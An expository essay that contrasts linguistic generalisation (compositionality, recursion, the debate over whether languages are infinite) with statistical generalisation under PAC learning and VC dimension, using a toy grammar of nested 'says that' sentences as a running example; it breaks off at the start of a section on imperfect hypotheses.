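# Linguistic generalisation and statistical generalisation: from "infinite use of finite means" to PAC learning

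## What are the two senses of generalisation?

In everyday use, to generalise is to go from familiar cases to new ones. Linguistics and machine learning each use the word more narrowly, in different senses. In linguistics, speakers generalise when they use their knowledge of words and the rules for combining them to understand a sentence that nobody has uttered before. In machine learning, the part of computer science concerned with programs that learn from examples, a program generalises if it makes few mistakes on new examples of the kind it trained on.

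Two imaginary learners show how a learner can generalise in one sense but not the other. Each reads a sentence, such as "Ann sleeps" or "Ann says that Ben sleeps", and has to name the person described as asleep. The rule learner picks the name directly before "sleeps". The position learner picks the first word of a two-word sentence, the fourth word of a five-word sentence, and the seventh word of any sentence with eight or more words. That works for "Ann says that Ben says that Carla sleeps", where the seventh word is "Carla". But in "Ann says that Ben says that Carla says that Dan sleeps", the position learner still picks "Carla", who is now talking. Sentences that long are rare, so both learners will usually get full marks on a test of ordinary sentences.

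### The two definitions

Linguistic generalisation means handling an unseen sentence correctly because it is made of known parts put together by known rules. A right answer reached for reasons unrelated to the sentence's structure does not count. *COGS* (2020), a test for programs that work out the meaning of sentences, gives the example "The boy loves the hedgehog", which anyone who has met its pieces in other sentences can understand.

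Such a sentence can be new to a lesser or greater degree. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) distinguishes tests that put a known word in a new role from tests that use a new structure. In the first kind, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training and only as an object in testing. In the second, for instance, phrases are nested three to twelve deep after training that stopped at two. The position learner would do well if only a name in a slot were new, since it copies whatever name it finds there, but it would fail on deeper nesting.

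Statistical generalisation is low average error on new examples drawn from the same distribution as the training examples. A distribution specifies how probable each kind of example is. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) define the term this way in *Position*. They point out that the definition is attractive because it doesn't depend on what the learner is learning about, so it applies unchanged to translation, image processing or anything else with a measurable error. It also makes no reference to rules or parts. The best-known theory of statistical generalisation is PAC learning ("probably approximately correct"). Under the definition in Boyd-Graber's *Introduction to Machine Learning*, the learner must, with high probability, have a small error under the training distribution.

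Error in PAC learning is an average over the distribution, so a mistake counts in proportion to how often it comes up. If a learner gets every sentence of some kind wrong, and that kind makes up a millionth of the distribution, those mistakes add a millionth to its error.

Linguistic generalisation overlaps with out-of-distribution generalisation, which is success on examples that the training distribution makes impossible or very rare, but each can occur without the other. Someone who has never met the sentence "Ben says that Ann sleeps" and works out its meaning from its parts has generalised linguistically, even if sentences of that sort are common. A program that learns to recognise animals in daylight photographs and then recognises them in photographs taken at night has generalised out of distribution, but no grammar is involved.

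### A toy grammar

English is too untidy for exact calculation, so it helps to have a language small enough to work out by hand. A string is a finite sequence of symbols, in this case words, whether or not it makes sense; "that Ann says says" is a string. A formal language is a set of strings. A grammar is a finite set of rules that determines which strings are sentences and how the rules build each one. According to the textbook chapter *Introduction to Formal Languages*, syntacticians of the early to mid 1950s modelled natural languages as sets of strings and took a grammar to be a mathematical device for listing the members of the set. Longley (2026), in the lecture *Context-free languages and grammars*, credits the Sanskrit scholar Pāṇini with pioneering the idea around 500–400 BCE, and presents it as a theory that covers both programming languages such as Java and human languages such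 as Greek.

The toy grammar has two rules for sentences:

- Sentence → N sleeps
- Sentence → N says that Sentence

N stands for any of ten names: Ann, Ben, Carla, David, Emma, Farid, Grace, Hugo, Ines, Jack. We build "Ann says that Ben sleeps" by applying the "says that" rule with Ann, which leaves a smaller sentence to fill in, and then filling it in with the "sleeps" rule and Ben. A sentence's depth is the number of times "says that" occurs in it, so this one has depth 1 and "Ann sleeps" has depth 0. The "says that" rule has a sentence inside it, so we can apply it again to its own result, and there is no deepest sentence. Two rules and ten names therefore give infinitely many sentences, a very small example of what Wilhelm von Humboldt called making infinite use of finite means.

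The grammar determines which strings are sentences but not how often each occurs. To define a training distribution, suppose that at each depth, the sentence goes one level deeper with probability 0.1 and stops with probability 0.9, and that each of the ten names is equally likely every time a name is chosen. The probability of depth *d* is then 0.9 × 0.1^*d*, and the probability of depth *d* or more is 0.1^*d*. A sentence of depth *d* contains *d* + 1 names, so there are 10^(*d*+1) different sentences at that depth.

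| Depth | Words in the sentence | Different sentences | Probability of this depth | Probability of this depth or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 8 | 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 11 | 10,000 | 0.0009 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 17 | 1,000,000 | 0.000009 | 0.00001 |

The two middle columns run in opposite directions. Almost all the sentences of the language are deep, but almost all those a learner will see are shallow. "Ann sleeps" alone has a probability of nine per cent, while any particular sentence of depth 3 has a probability of nine in a hundred million.

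### Samples, tests and hypotheses

A learner sees only a sample from the distribution. The usual assumption is that the examples are independent and all come from the same distribution, like repeated rolls of the same dice. A sample of 1,000 sentences from the toy distribution will contain roughly 900 of depth 0, 90 of depth 1, nine of depth 2 and one deeper sentence.

A learner is trained on one set of examples, the training set, and its error is then measured on another, the test set. Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, describes the standard procedure of collecting a single dataset and splitting it at random into these two sets. This is a good way to measure statistical generalisation, but any accidental pattern in the training set will also hold, approximately, in the test set. Linzen's example comes from a task in which a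 program has to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it, or neither. When asked for a contradiction, the people who wrote the data often just added the word "not". Programs trained on the data learned to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction. This improves their test scores, but a sentence containing "not" can also follow from another sentence, as "the man is not sleeping" follows from "the man is awake".

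The position learner benefits from the same arrangement, and in the toy language we can calculate by how much. It makes mistakes only on sentences of depth 3 or more, which are one in a thousand. Even in those, the seventh word matches the sleeper's name one time in ten by chance, so its error rate is 0.0009. It has a 91 per cent chance of a perfect score on a test of 100 sentences. On a test of 10,000, it would almost certainly make at least one mistake, but it would still score about 99.9 per cent, and few people would investigate the remaining 0.1 per cent. If every sentence in the test had depth 3, it would score ten per cent, the same as picking names at random.

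McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) showed that real systems do this too. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, they trained 100 copies of BERT, a language-processing network from 2018, on the kind of inference task just described. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting values of one final component. All of them scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on a test set of the same kind as the training set. McCoy and colleagues then tested each copy on recognising that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Scores on this test ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

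The same pattern appears in systems newer than BERT. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) compares a recursive method of working through nested expressions with one that writes out its reasoning as a single chain. Given enough training examples, both methods were close to perfect on new expressions from the training distribution. Large gaps appeared only when the test distribution changed.

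In learning theory, "pick the name before *sleeps*" and "pick the word at such-and-such a position" are two hypotheses, and the set of rules or functions a learner chooses from is its hypothesis class. More than a third of 1,000-sentence samples from the toy distribution contain nothing deeper than 2. On such a sample both hypotheses are right every time, and so are countless others that fail at depth 4 or at depth 40. The philosopher Saul Kripke made the same point with arithmetic, in an example that Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) take up in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. "Quus" gives the same answer as "plus" when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. Someone who has only added numbers below 57 has equal evidence for both.

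A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one hypothesis to another when both fit the data. The word "bias" isn't a criticism here, since a learner without one would have no reason to predict anything about a case it hasn't seen. According to *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), the further a learner is to go beyond its training distribution, the more it has to assume about the world.

An inductive bias can be an explicit preference, such as one for short rules, but it can also come from how a learner's memory works. He and Wu (2026), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, describe two learners that must repeat a string backwards. One stores each symbol under its position, so if its training stopped at 40 symbols, it has learned nothing about what to do with position 41. The other moves a counter up one step for each symbol it receives. To answer, it repeatedly looks up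 the symbol it received the last time the counter had its current reading, then moves the counter down one step. It only checks whether two readings are the same and never uses the number itself. By He and Wu's count, it can be in only eight different situations, all of which already occur in strings of length 2, so a string of length 500 contains no situation it hasn't met.

### Language models and the dispute

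Most of the learners in current debates are neural networks. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a textbook, describes a neural network as a set of small computing units, each of which multiplies a list of input numbers by its own weights and produces a single number. Training adjusts the weights little by little to reduce the error. Each setting of the weights is one hypothesis, so a network with billions of weights has an enormous hypothesis class. Most current language models use a neural network design called the transformer, which was introduced in 2017 for machine translation. When a transformer processes a word, it can draw directly on other words in the text, including distant ones.

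A language model is a system trained to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. It assigns a probability to every possible token. After "so long and thanks for", in Jurafsky and Martin's example, "all" gets a high probability and "of" a low one. In the toy language, an ideal model would give "sleeps" a probability of 0.9 and "says" 0.1 after any name, whether it is the first in the sentence or the fortieth. A model that got the fortieth wrong would rarely be penalised, because very few sentences contain that many names.

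Next-token prediction trains a system for statistical generalisation. The dispute is over whether a system trained this way can also generalise linguistically. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) traces the wider argument about statistical learners and grammar to Noam Chomsky's 1957 work and credits language models with reviving it.

Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) answer no in *Large language models are not about natural language*. They hold that a language model is a probabilistic analysis of strings that have lost their structure, whereas the human mind has a recursive procedure that builds the hierarchical structures that determine what a sentence means. They were responding to Futrell and Mahowald (2026), who argue in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* that such models learn nontrivial parts of linguistic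 structure but do not replace linguistic theory. Futrell and Mahowald reply in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) that a system that learns from strings is not restricted to representing strings, and that a model can be both probabilistic and hierarchical. The toy grammar with its probabilities is a small example of such a model. They say that experiments are needed to determine whether any given network has learned one.

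Barman and colleagues have a different worry, about the experiments. Experiments can test a model on only finitely many cases, and they argue that success on those cases, even ones from outside the training distribution, does not by itself show that the model has acquired the rule.

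## How do speakers understand sentences they have never met?

People understand new sentences all the time, usually without noticing that they are new. Since the nineteenth century, several writers have treated this as one of the main things a theory of language has to explain. They share the idea that speakers know a limited stock of parts and a limited number of ways to combine them. But they interpret this idea differently, and critics have questioned whether the possible combinations are unlimited and whether the parts are as small as claimed.

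### From Humboldt to Chomsky

The phrase "infinite use of finite means" comes from Wilhelm von Humboldt, a Prussian statesman and linguist. It appears in the introduction to his work on Kawi, a literary language of Java, published in 1836, a year after his death. Humboldt reasoned that a language has limited resources but must express everything people can think, which is unlimited. He did not have an endless list of sentences in mind, and using an old word for a new purpose would also count.

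According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm von Humboldt*, Humboldt thought language was real only in the moment of speaking, which made it an activity rather than a product. In the interview *Wilhelm von Humboldt* (Trabant and McElvenny, 2022), the Humboldt scholar Jürgen Trabant explains that Humboldt called the structure of a language its "dead skeleton" and thought that knowing the living language also required studying speech and literature.

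The logician Gottlob Frege put the problem more sharply in "Compound Thoughts" (1923). The essay begins, "It is astonishing what language can do." A speaker can use a few syllables to express a thought that nobody has had before, and a listener will understand it. Frege argued that this is possible because we can distinguish parts in the thought that correspond to parts of the sentence. But the parts also have to combine into a single thought, since "Ann, Ben, sleep" is only a list. Frege therefore held that some parts are incomplete and have gaps for other parts to fill. "And", for example, has gaps for two thoughts and combines them into a third.

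Noam Chomsky's *Syntactic Structures* (1957) said that a grammar should generate all the grammatical sentences of a language and none of the ungrammatical strings. Chomsky pointed out that a speaker's experience of a language is finite and accidental, yet the speaker can produce and understand an indefinite number of new sentences. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse order are not, although in 1957 it was safe to assume that neither string had ever occurred in English. Chomsky concluded that being grammatical is different from being familiar or being probable under the statistical models of the time.

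Chomsky connected this to Humboldt in the preface to *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), a passage that Inquiry Into Inquiry's *Infinite Uses → Finite Means* (2013) reproduces. According to Chomsky, Humboldt saw that a grammar must describe the processes that make infinite use possible, but he lacked the technical devices to express a system of recursive processes (processes that can apply to their own results). Mathematicians had developed those devices only in the previous thirty years or so.

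*Cartesian Linguistics* (1966) extended the lineage back to Descartes. Chomsky described ordinary speech there as creative because it is constantly new, free from control by outside stimuli, and still appropriate to the situation. A grammar of the 1957 kind helps explain only the newness. It does not explain why somebody chose to say this sentence now, which was a large part of what interested Humboldt. Chomsky reinterpreted Humboldt's finite means as a finite set of rules and his infinite use as the infinite set of sentences that the rules generate.

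It is debatable how closely this follows Humboldt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he criticised attempts to find a single Philosophical Grammar underlying all languages, because in practice they forced Latin and French categories onto languages that lacked them. But Humboldt believed in universals and looked for a prototype of the procedures that speech requires in every language. The encyclopedia calls this prototype a generative notion, so Chomsky's claim that Humboldt was a forerunner is selective but has some basis.

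### The mechanism in the toy language

A speaker of the toy language from the previous section has to learn ten names and two rules. Someone who memorised the sentences as a list instead would need 11,110 entries to cover everything up to depth 3, and would still not understand the 100,000 sentences at depth 4.

Take "Carla says that Ann says that Ben sleeps". The rules build it from the outside in:

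1. Sentence
2. Carla says that Sentence
3. Carla says that Ann says that Sentence
4. Carla says that Ann says that Ben sleeps

The meaning comes together in the other direction, starting with the innermost clause:

1. "Ben" stands for Ben. The "sleeps" rule takes a person and gives the condition that this person is asleep. Result: that Ben is asleep.
2. The "says that" rule takes a person and a condition, and gives the condition that the person says the first condition holds. With Ann, the result is: that Ann says that Ben is asleep.
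3. The same rule applies again, with Carla and the result of step 2. Result: that Carla says that Ann says that Ben is asleep.

A listener can understand this sentence on first hearing without any information specific to it. Step 3 repeats step 2 on a larger input, so a more deeply nested sentence takes more steps but no more knowledge.

The meanings here are conditions, which may or may not hold. For some fragments of English, the meanings could simply be true and false. Wei (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization*, constructs one such fragment from "true", "false", "both … and", "either … or" and "it is not the case that". One of its sentences is "either both true and it is not the case that false or false", which we can work out from the inside. "It is not the case that false" is true, so the "both … and" part is true, and so is the whole sentence. Truth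 values are not enough for "says that", because whether Ben is asleep does not settle whether Ann says he is.

### Compositionality

Compositionality is the principle that the meaning of a sentence depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. The logician Richard Montague gave it a mathematical form in 1970, which Wei writes as follows:

m(F_γ(e₁, …, e_k)) = G_γ(m(e₁), …, m(e_k))

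- γ (gamma) is the name of a rule, such as the "says that" rule.
- e₁, …, e_k are the expressions that the rule combines, and k is how many of them there are. For the "says that" rule, k is 2: a name and a sentence.
- F_γ is what the rule does to expressions. Here it writes the name, then "says that", then the sentence.
- G_γ is what the same rule does to meanings. Here it takes a person and a condition and gives the condition that the person says so.
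- m is the function that gives each expression its meaning.

On the left side of the equation, we combine the expressions and then take the meaning of the result, while on the right we take the meaning of each expression and then combine those meanings. The two results must be equal. Mathematicians call a function with this property a homomorphism. Since G_γ applies to any suitable meanings, including those it has already produced, a finite set of rules determines a meaning for every sentence, however deeply nested.

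We can test the equation because it implies that swapping one expression for another with the same meaning can't change the meaning of the sentence. Suppose that Ben is also known as Benny, but Ann doesn't know this. Many people would accept "Ann says that Ben sleeps" and reject "Ann says that Benny sleeps". So either compositionality fails here or the meaning of a name is more than the person it stands for. Frege took the second option in 1892.

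Another problem is that the equation is very easy to satisfy. Wei cites a 1994 proof by Wlodek Zadrozny that one can construct a compositional semantic function for any language and any assignment of meanings. In a language without synonyms, for example, "Ann says that Ben sleeps" could mean that it is raining, "Ann says that Carla sleeps" could mean that copper conducts electricity, and so on without any pattern. No two expressions share a meaning, so the meanings of the parts identify the parts, and the parts identify the sentence. G_γ exists, but it is an infinite table that nobody could learn. Compositionality explains how people understand new sentences only if people can learn the operations on meanings from a limited number of cases.

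### Davidson's argument from learning

The philosopher Donald Davidson turned this requirement into an argument in "Theories of Meaning and Learnable Languages" (1965). He called an expression a semantical primitive if the rules for sentences without it don't determine the meanings of the sentences that contain it. "Ben" is a primitive of the toy language. "Ann says that Ben sleeps" isn't, because its meaning follows from rules and words that the speaker uses elsewhere.

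A language that people learn must have finitely many primitives. If it had infinitely many, then however many sentences a learner had mastered, there would be others whose meanings did not follow from anything learned so far. Each new primitive takes some time to learn, people do not suddenly start intuiting meanings without any rule, and lives are finite, so nobody could learn the language.

Davidson used this against several theories of the day. One was Israel Scheffler's account of reported speech, which treated "that snow is white" in "Tonkin said that snow is white" as a single predicate of utterances whose parts contribute nothing to its meaning. In the toy language, if "says-that-Ben-sleeps" is a single word, then "says-that-Ann-says-that-Ben-sleeps" is another, and so on, so the vocabulary is infinite.

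The argument shows that a finite theory of the language must exist, but it doesn't show that speakers know such a theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* compares speakers to cyclists, who need not know the complicated equations their movements conform to. It also points out that different sets of axioms about words can yield the same theorems about sentences, so a speaker who understands every sentence correctly might be using any of these sets.

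### Productivity and systematicity

In 1988, as part of a challenge to neural networks, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished two abilities that the examples so far have not separated. Productivity is the ability to handle ever longer or more deeply nested expressions. Systematicity is the ability to handle new combinations of known parts. For example, people who understand "Ann says that Ben sleeps" also understand "Ben says that Ann sleeps".

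A language can allow systematicity without productivity, or the reverse. If we limit the toy language to depth 1, it has 110 sentences and little or no productivity, but a speaker can still swap the names around. If we instead allow any depth but only one name, there are infinitely many sentences ("Ann says that Ann says that Ann sleeps") but no names to swap. The position learner from the previous section has systematicity up to depth 2, but not productivity.

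Systematicity is also easier to observe than productivity. We can check it in a few minutes with short sentences. Nobody can observe a person understanding infinitely many sentences, so we can only infer unlimited productivity by extrapolating from what people do to what they could do in principle.

### Competence, performance and nesting

Chomsky justifies that extrapolation with the distinction in *Aspects* between competence and performance. Competence is a speaker's knowledge of the language, most of it tacit. Performance is how the speaker uses that knowledge on a given occasion, with limited memory, distractions and slips of the tongue.

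The distinction matters most for clauses nested in the middle of other clauses. The toy language adds each new clause at the end, so a listener can process "Carla says that" before hearing the next clause. Nesting is harder. "The rat the cat bit died" is manageable, but applying the same rule once more gives "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died", which most people cannot follow. It means that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat, and the rat died. Three subjects arrive before the first verb, and the listener has to remember all of them until their verbs arrive.

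In a 2007 study of seven European languages, Fred Karlsson analysed 119 examples from real use of clauses nested in the middle more than once. The deepest had three levels, all the deep ones were in writing, and speech had practically none. Sentences on the pattern of the rat, the cat and the dog did not occur. Wei, citing Karlsson, reports that depth rarely exceeds five for nesting of every kind, including the easy kind at the end of a sentence. In the toy distribution, one sentence in a million goes deeper than that.

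Generative linguists reply that these are limits on memory. People who can multiply two-digit numbers in their heads but need paper for six-digit ones use the same rules of multiplication for both. Likewise, most readers can work out what happened to the rat with paper and some patience. Karlsson concluded instead that unlimited nesting in the middle is not a central feature of language in use.

Experiments offer some support for each side. In 1999, Edward Gibson and James Thomas had people rate sentences such as "The apartment that the maid who the service had sent over was well decorated". The sentence has no verb for "the maid", but readers rated such sentences about as highly as the complete versions, as one would expect if they had run out of memory and forgotten that "the maid" needed a verb. It also means that their judgements, which linguists usually use as evidence of competence,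 stop matching the grammatical rule at about this depth of embedding. Shravan Vasishth and colleagues found in 2010 that German readers did not experience the same illusion. German puts many verbs at the end of the clause, so practice seems to shift the limit, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed memory store that is independent of the language.

Test designers have to choose between the two standards. SLOG, a 2023 successor to COGS, nests phrases up to twelve deep, far beyond what people say. According to Wei, this depth is deliberate, because SLOG is meant to measure linguistic competence rather than reproduce human limitations.

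### Is a language infinite?

The toy language is infinite because we defined it by its rules, whereas linguists infer the rules of English from a finite number of judgements. Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz have argued since 2005 that no one has shown English, or any other natural language, to have infinitely many sentences.

The usual argument that phrases have no maximum length is an induction. "Very nice" is grammatical, and adding another "very" to a grammatical phrase of this kind gives a grammatical phrase, so there is no longest one. Pullum (2012), in *Applying Logic to the Study of Human Language Syntax*, objects that the second premise assumes what it should prove. One could argue in the same way that a person can live to any age, because one more year is always possible. Grammaticality may fade out as phrases get longer, as the chance of another birthday does with age. A long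 run of successes doesn't settle the question either. Pullum's example is a well-known estimate of the number of primes below *x*, which is too high for every *x* that anyone had checked, up to 100 trillion, but too low for infinitely many larger values.

Appealing to recursion doesn't establish that language is infinite. *Recursion, Infinity, and Modeling* (2010) points out that linguists often argue that language is infinite because it is recursive, and also that it is recursive because it is infinite, which is circular. A recursive rule also doesn't guarantee infinitely many sentences. Nefdt (2024), in *Pullum's philosophy of linguistics*, describes a small grammar by Pullum and Scholz whose vocabulary lets its recursive rule apply only once.

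Some languages may lack rules for repeatedly putting one clause inside another. Daniel Everett reported in 2005 that Pirahã, a language of the Brazilian Amazon, has no clauses inside clauses, though other linguists dispute his analysis. Nicholas Evans found in 1995 that in Kayardild, an Australian language, the case marking on a relative clause prevents a second one from going inside it. Kornai's *Resolving the Infinitude Controversy* (2014) argues that, by the measures of information theory, languages without recursion are neither exceptional nor functionally inferior. Chomsky's defenders consider such languages irrelevant. *Fiat Recursio*, published in *Inference*, distinguishes recursion, a property of the procedure that builds sentences, from putting one sentence inside another, which a language may or may not allow.

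Nefdt reports a related reply to Pullum and Scholz by Riny Huybregts, who argues that the generative procedure can be unbounded even if the set of sentences it produces is finite. Similarly, the method for adding numbers has no upper limit, although a calculator's display has eight digits. This reply protects the claim that the procedure is unbounded but makes it harder to test. As in Kripke's "quus" problem, a procedure that stops at depth 40 would fit everything anyone has ever said just as well.

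Langendoen (2010), in *Just how big are natural languages?*, agrees with Pullum and Scholz that whether natural languages are infinite is an open question, although Langendoen and Paul Postal had argued in 1984 that languages are too large to be sets. Langendoen proposes asking what a community needs to be able to express. If it needs only *k* simple sentences and their combinations using "not", "and" and "or", then one sentence for each logically distinct claim gives 2^(2^*k*) sentences. This number is 16 for two simple sentences and over four billion for five, but it is always finite. A community that needs to report what others say about what others say, without limit, would have an infinite language.

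The best argument for infinity is probably simplicity. Stopping the toy language at depth 3 would take seven rules instead of two, because each depth would need its own kind of sentence. *Syntactic Structures* defended the assumption on the same grounds, saying that linguists assume languages are infinite to simplify the description, since a grammar without recursive devices would be prohibitively complex. Pullum accepts that recursive grammars are shorter but suspects that linguists have mistaken a convenience of their notation for a fact about language. He would rather write a grammar as a set of constraints, such as "the subject of a clause precedes the predicate", which can be true of a language of any size. Nefdt replies that the two kinds of grammar often describe the same sets of strings, so leaving the size open could be a quirk of notation too. That seems right, and the infinity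 of English remains a reasonable but unconfirmed modelling assumption.

### Stored phrases

Usage-based linguists question the "finite means" half of the slogan. They think speakers store a great many ready-made phrases and patterns, and that children build up general rules slowly, one item at a time.

In *Constructing a Language* (2003), the psychologist Michael Tomasello describes children who start with whole phrases and with frames tied to particular words, such as "more ___" or "where's the ___?". In an experiment he ran with Patricia Brooks, two-year-olds heard a made-up verb in sentences like "The sock is tamming". When the experimenters showed them a dog making something tam and asked what the dog was doing, hardly any said it was "tamming" the thing, as an adult easily would. Tomasello infers that these children did not yet have a general rule for subjects, verbs and objects.

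Generativists answer that children know more than their speech shows. In 2006, Yael Gertner, Cynthia Fisher and Julie Eisengart played "The duck is gorping the bunny" to 21-month-olds in front of two videos, and the children looked longer at the one in which the duck acted on the bunny. They had never heard the verb, so they must have used word order. Tomasello and colleagues repeated the experiment in German and found that children of that age succeeded only if they had first practised on similar sentences with familiar verbs. The children in the original study may therefore have learned some of the pattern during the experiment.

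Julian Pine and Elena Lieven observed in 1997 that young children use few nouns with both "a" and "the", as if they had stored "a cookie" and "the dog" as units. Charles Yang replied in 2013 that a general rule would produce the same pattern. Most nouns in any sample of speech occur only once or twice, and a noun that occurs once can't occur with both words. Yang calculated how much overlap a general rule should produce, given how often each noun occurs, and the children's speech matched it. So using few nouns with both words is, by itself, poor evidence that a speaker lacks the rule.

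Adele Goldberg's version of the view concerns adults, who understand "She sneezed the napkin off the table" although "sneeze" normally takes no object. Goldberg argues that the pattern itself, "someone verbs something somewhere", carries the meaning of causing something to move. Chomsky has long regarded such constructions as by-products of more general principles. In the homomorphism, though, Goldberg's pattern is simply another rule γ with its own G_γ. A fixed idiom such as "kick the bucket" is another primitive, and Davidson's argument allows any finite number of those. Goldberg and Chomsky disagree about how many parts there are and how large they can be, but both accounts need parts that combine.

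### If language is finite

Even if Pullum's doubts are justified and English has only finitely many sentences, people would still understand new ones. Pullum observes that creativity does not depend on infinity, since poets will not run out of new haiku even though only finitely many are possible.

Most of Davidson's argument survives as well. The toy language has ten billion sentences at depth 9 alone, and hearing each once, at one per second, would take about 317 years. No speaker could learn them as a list. But the argument is now a practical one, because a finite list is only too long to learn, by an amount that depends on the size of the language, whereas an infinite list is impossible for any mortal learner. Systematicity is unaffected, because speakers can still swap names at any depth the language allows. Productivity becomes a matter of degree, measured by how far beyond their experience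 speakers can go before they fail. In a small enough language, speakers could memorise every sentence instead of learning the parts, and the philosopher Gareth Evans later imagined a language of just a hundred sentences to ask how we could tell which they had done.

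## What does PAC learning promise?

In the theory of statistical generalisation, a learner is anything that receives examples and then answers new questions. The theory is about how many examples a learner needs before its answers are reliably good. It leaves aside what goes on inside the learner, including whether a person has memorised a language or learned its parts.

The definition of PAC learning comes from Leslie Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). Valiant, a computer scientist, was interested in skills such as recognising a table, which people learn without being able to state the procedure they use.

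### Valiant's definition

The modern definition has several parts, listed here for the task of naming the person asleep in a sentence of the toy language.

- The target is the function that gives the right answer every time. The learner doesn't know it, but knows a class of hypotheses that contains it.
- The learner doesn't know the distribution, D, either.
- The sample consists of *m* sentences drawn independently from D, each with its right answer.
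- The error of a hypothesis is the probability that it gives a wrong answer on a new sentence drawn from D.
- The accuracy parameter, ε (epsilon), is the largest error we are willing to accept.
- The confidence parameter, δ (delta), is the largest acceptable probability that the learner ends up with an error above ε.
- The learner must also be efficient. The number of examples and the computing time may grow only as a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem.

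A class is PAC learnable if one learner can do all this for every target in the class, every D, and every choice of ε and δ. "Probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε. We need δ because a sample can be unrepresentative by chance. For example, there is a 12 per cent chance that 20 sentences from the toy distribution all have depth 0. We need ε because even a typical sample leaves out the rarest kinds of sentence.

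In Valiant's own, slightly different version, the learner received only positive examples of a concept but could also ask an oracle whether a given case was an instance of it. The final hypothesis could miss some instances but could never accept a non-instance. A single number set both the accuracy and the confidence.

Valiant explained the probabilities with an urn of marbles. Suppose it holds ten types of marble, in unknown proportions, and we want to be 99 per cent sure that the types we haven't drawn make up less than one per cent of the urn. By Valiant's formula, about 2,900 draws are enough, whatever the proportions are. We may still have missed several types, but they are probably rare even when counted together.

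*PAC Learning to Sample* (Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis, 2026) contrasts PAC learning with the older theory of identification in the limit. In the older theory, an adversary may choose the order of the examples, and the learner must eventually stop making mistakes, but the time this takes is unspecified. In PAC learning, the examples are random, the learner may keep making rare mistakes, and we can calculate in advance how much data it needs. The paper applies the PAC standards to learners that produce sentences instead of classifying them.

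### How many examples are enough?

The calculation is short if the hypothesis class H is finite and contains a perfect hypothesis. Suppose the learner picks any hypothesis that gets every example in its sample right.

1. Call a hypothesis bad if its error is greater than ε. A bad hypothesis gets a random example right with probability less than 1 − ε.
2. The examples are independent, so it gets all *m* of them right with probability less than (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most e^(−ε*m*).
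3. There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, where |H| is the size of the class. The probability that at least one of them fits the whole sample is therefore at most |H| × e^(−ε*m*).
4. If no bad hypothesis fits the sample, the learner can't pick one. To make the probability in step 3 at most δ, we need

*m* ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For a class of 2^20 hypotheses (a little over a million), with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, ln|H| is 13.86 and ln(1/δ) is 4.61. Their sum divided by 0.05 is 369.4, so 370 examples are enough. Doubling the number of hypotheses adds only 14 examples, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the class size. Halving ε doubles the number of examples.

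We can apply this to the toy language. Let each hypothesis be a table that lists which name to pick, by position, at each depth from 0 to 9. At greater depths, every table picks the last name, which is the right answer. There is one name to choose from at depth 0, two at depth 1, and so on up to ten at depth 9, so there are 10!, or 3,628,800, tables. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the learner needs 395 examples. But sentences of depth 2 or more make up only one per cent of the distribution, so a table can be wrong at every depth from 2 to 9 and still satisfy the guarantee. To rule out tables that are wrong at depth 3, we have to lower ε to about 0.0008, which requires about 24,600 examples. Each further level requires ten times as many examples.

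The formula leaves out computing time, which Valiant pointed out can be the real obstacle. In a code with a 128-bit key, each possible key can be treated as a hypothesis about the first bit of the encrypted message. By the formula, 1,867 examples are enough to make almost any key that fits them 95 per cent accurate. But a learner that could find such a key in a reasonable time would have broken the code. So if secure codes exist, some functions that are easy to compute can't be learned efficiently.

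### Infinite classes and VC dimension

The formula is useless for an infinite class, yet some infinite classes are easy to learn. Suppose a community accepts sentences of the toy language only up to some depth *k*, and a learner must find out which sentences the community accepts. The learner has one hypothesis for each *k*, plus one for a community with no limit.

The class can label a single sentence of depth 3 either way, since *k* = 2 rejects it and *k* = 3 accepts it. If we add a sentence of depth 5, the class can produce only three of the four possible labellings, because no hypothesis accepts the sentence of depth 5 and rejects the one of depth 3. The same is true of any other pair of sentences with different depths, and two sentences of the same depth always get the same label.

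The VC dimension of a class, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of examples that the class can label in every possible way. The class of depth limits has a VC dimension of 1. A finite class of 2^20 hypotheses has a VC dimension of at most 20, because labelling *d* examples in every possible way takes 2^*d* hypotheses.

If the community could accept any set of depths, such as only 0, 3 and 17, the VC dimension would be infinite. A learner that had seen every depth up to 16 would still not know whether the community accepted depth 17. For any sample size, D could be uniform over so many depths that the sample would miss most of them. In 1989, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues showed that a finite VC dimension is the essential condition for learning under an arbitrary distribution.

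VC dimension is not the same as the number of adjustable parameters. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, give the example of the curves sin(α*x*), which have one parameter, α, but infinite VC dimension. This is because a large enough α makes the curve oscillate fast enough to fit any labelling of suitably chosen points.

### When no hypothesis is perfect

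Usually no hypothesis in the class is right every time. In the toy language, even the best possible guess at the word after a name is wrong ten per cent of the time. The most we can ask is that the learner's error be close to that of the best hypothesis in the class.

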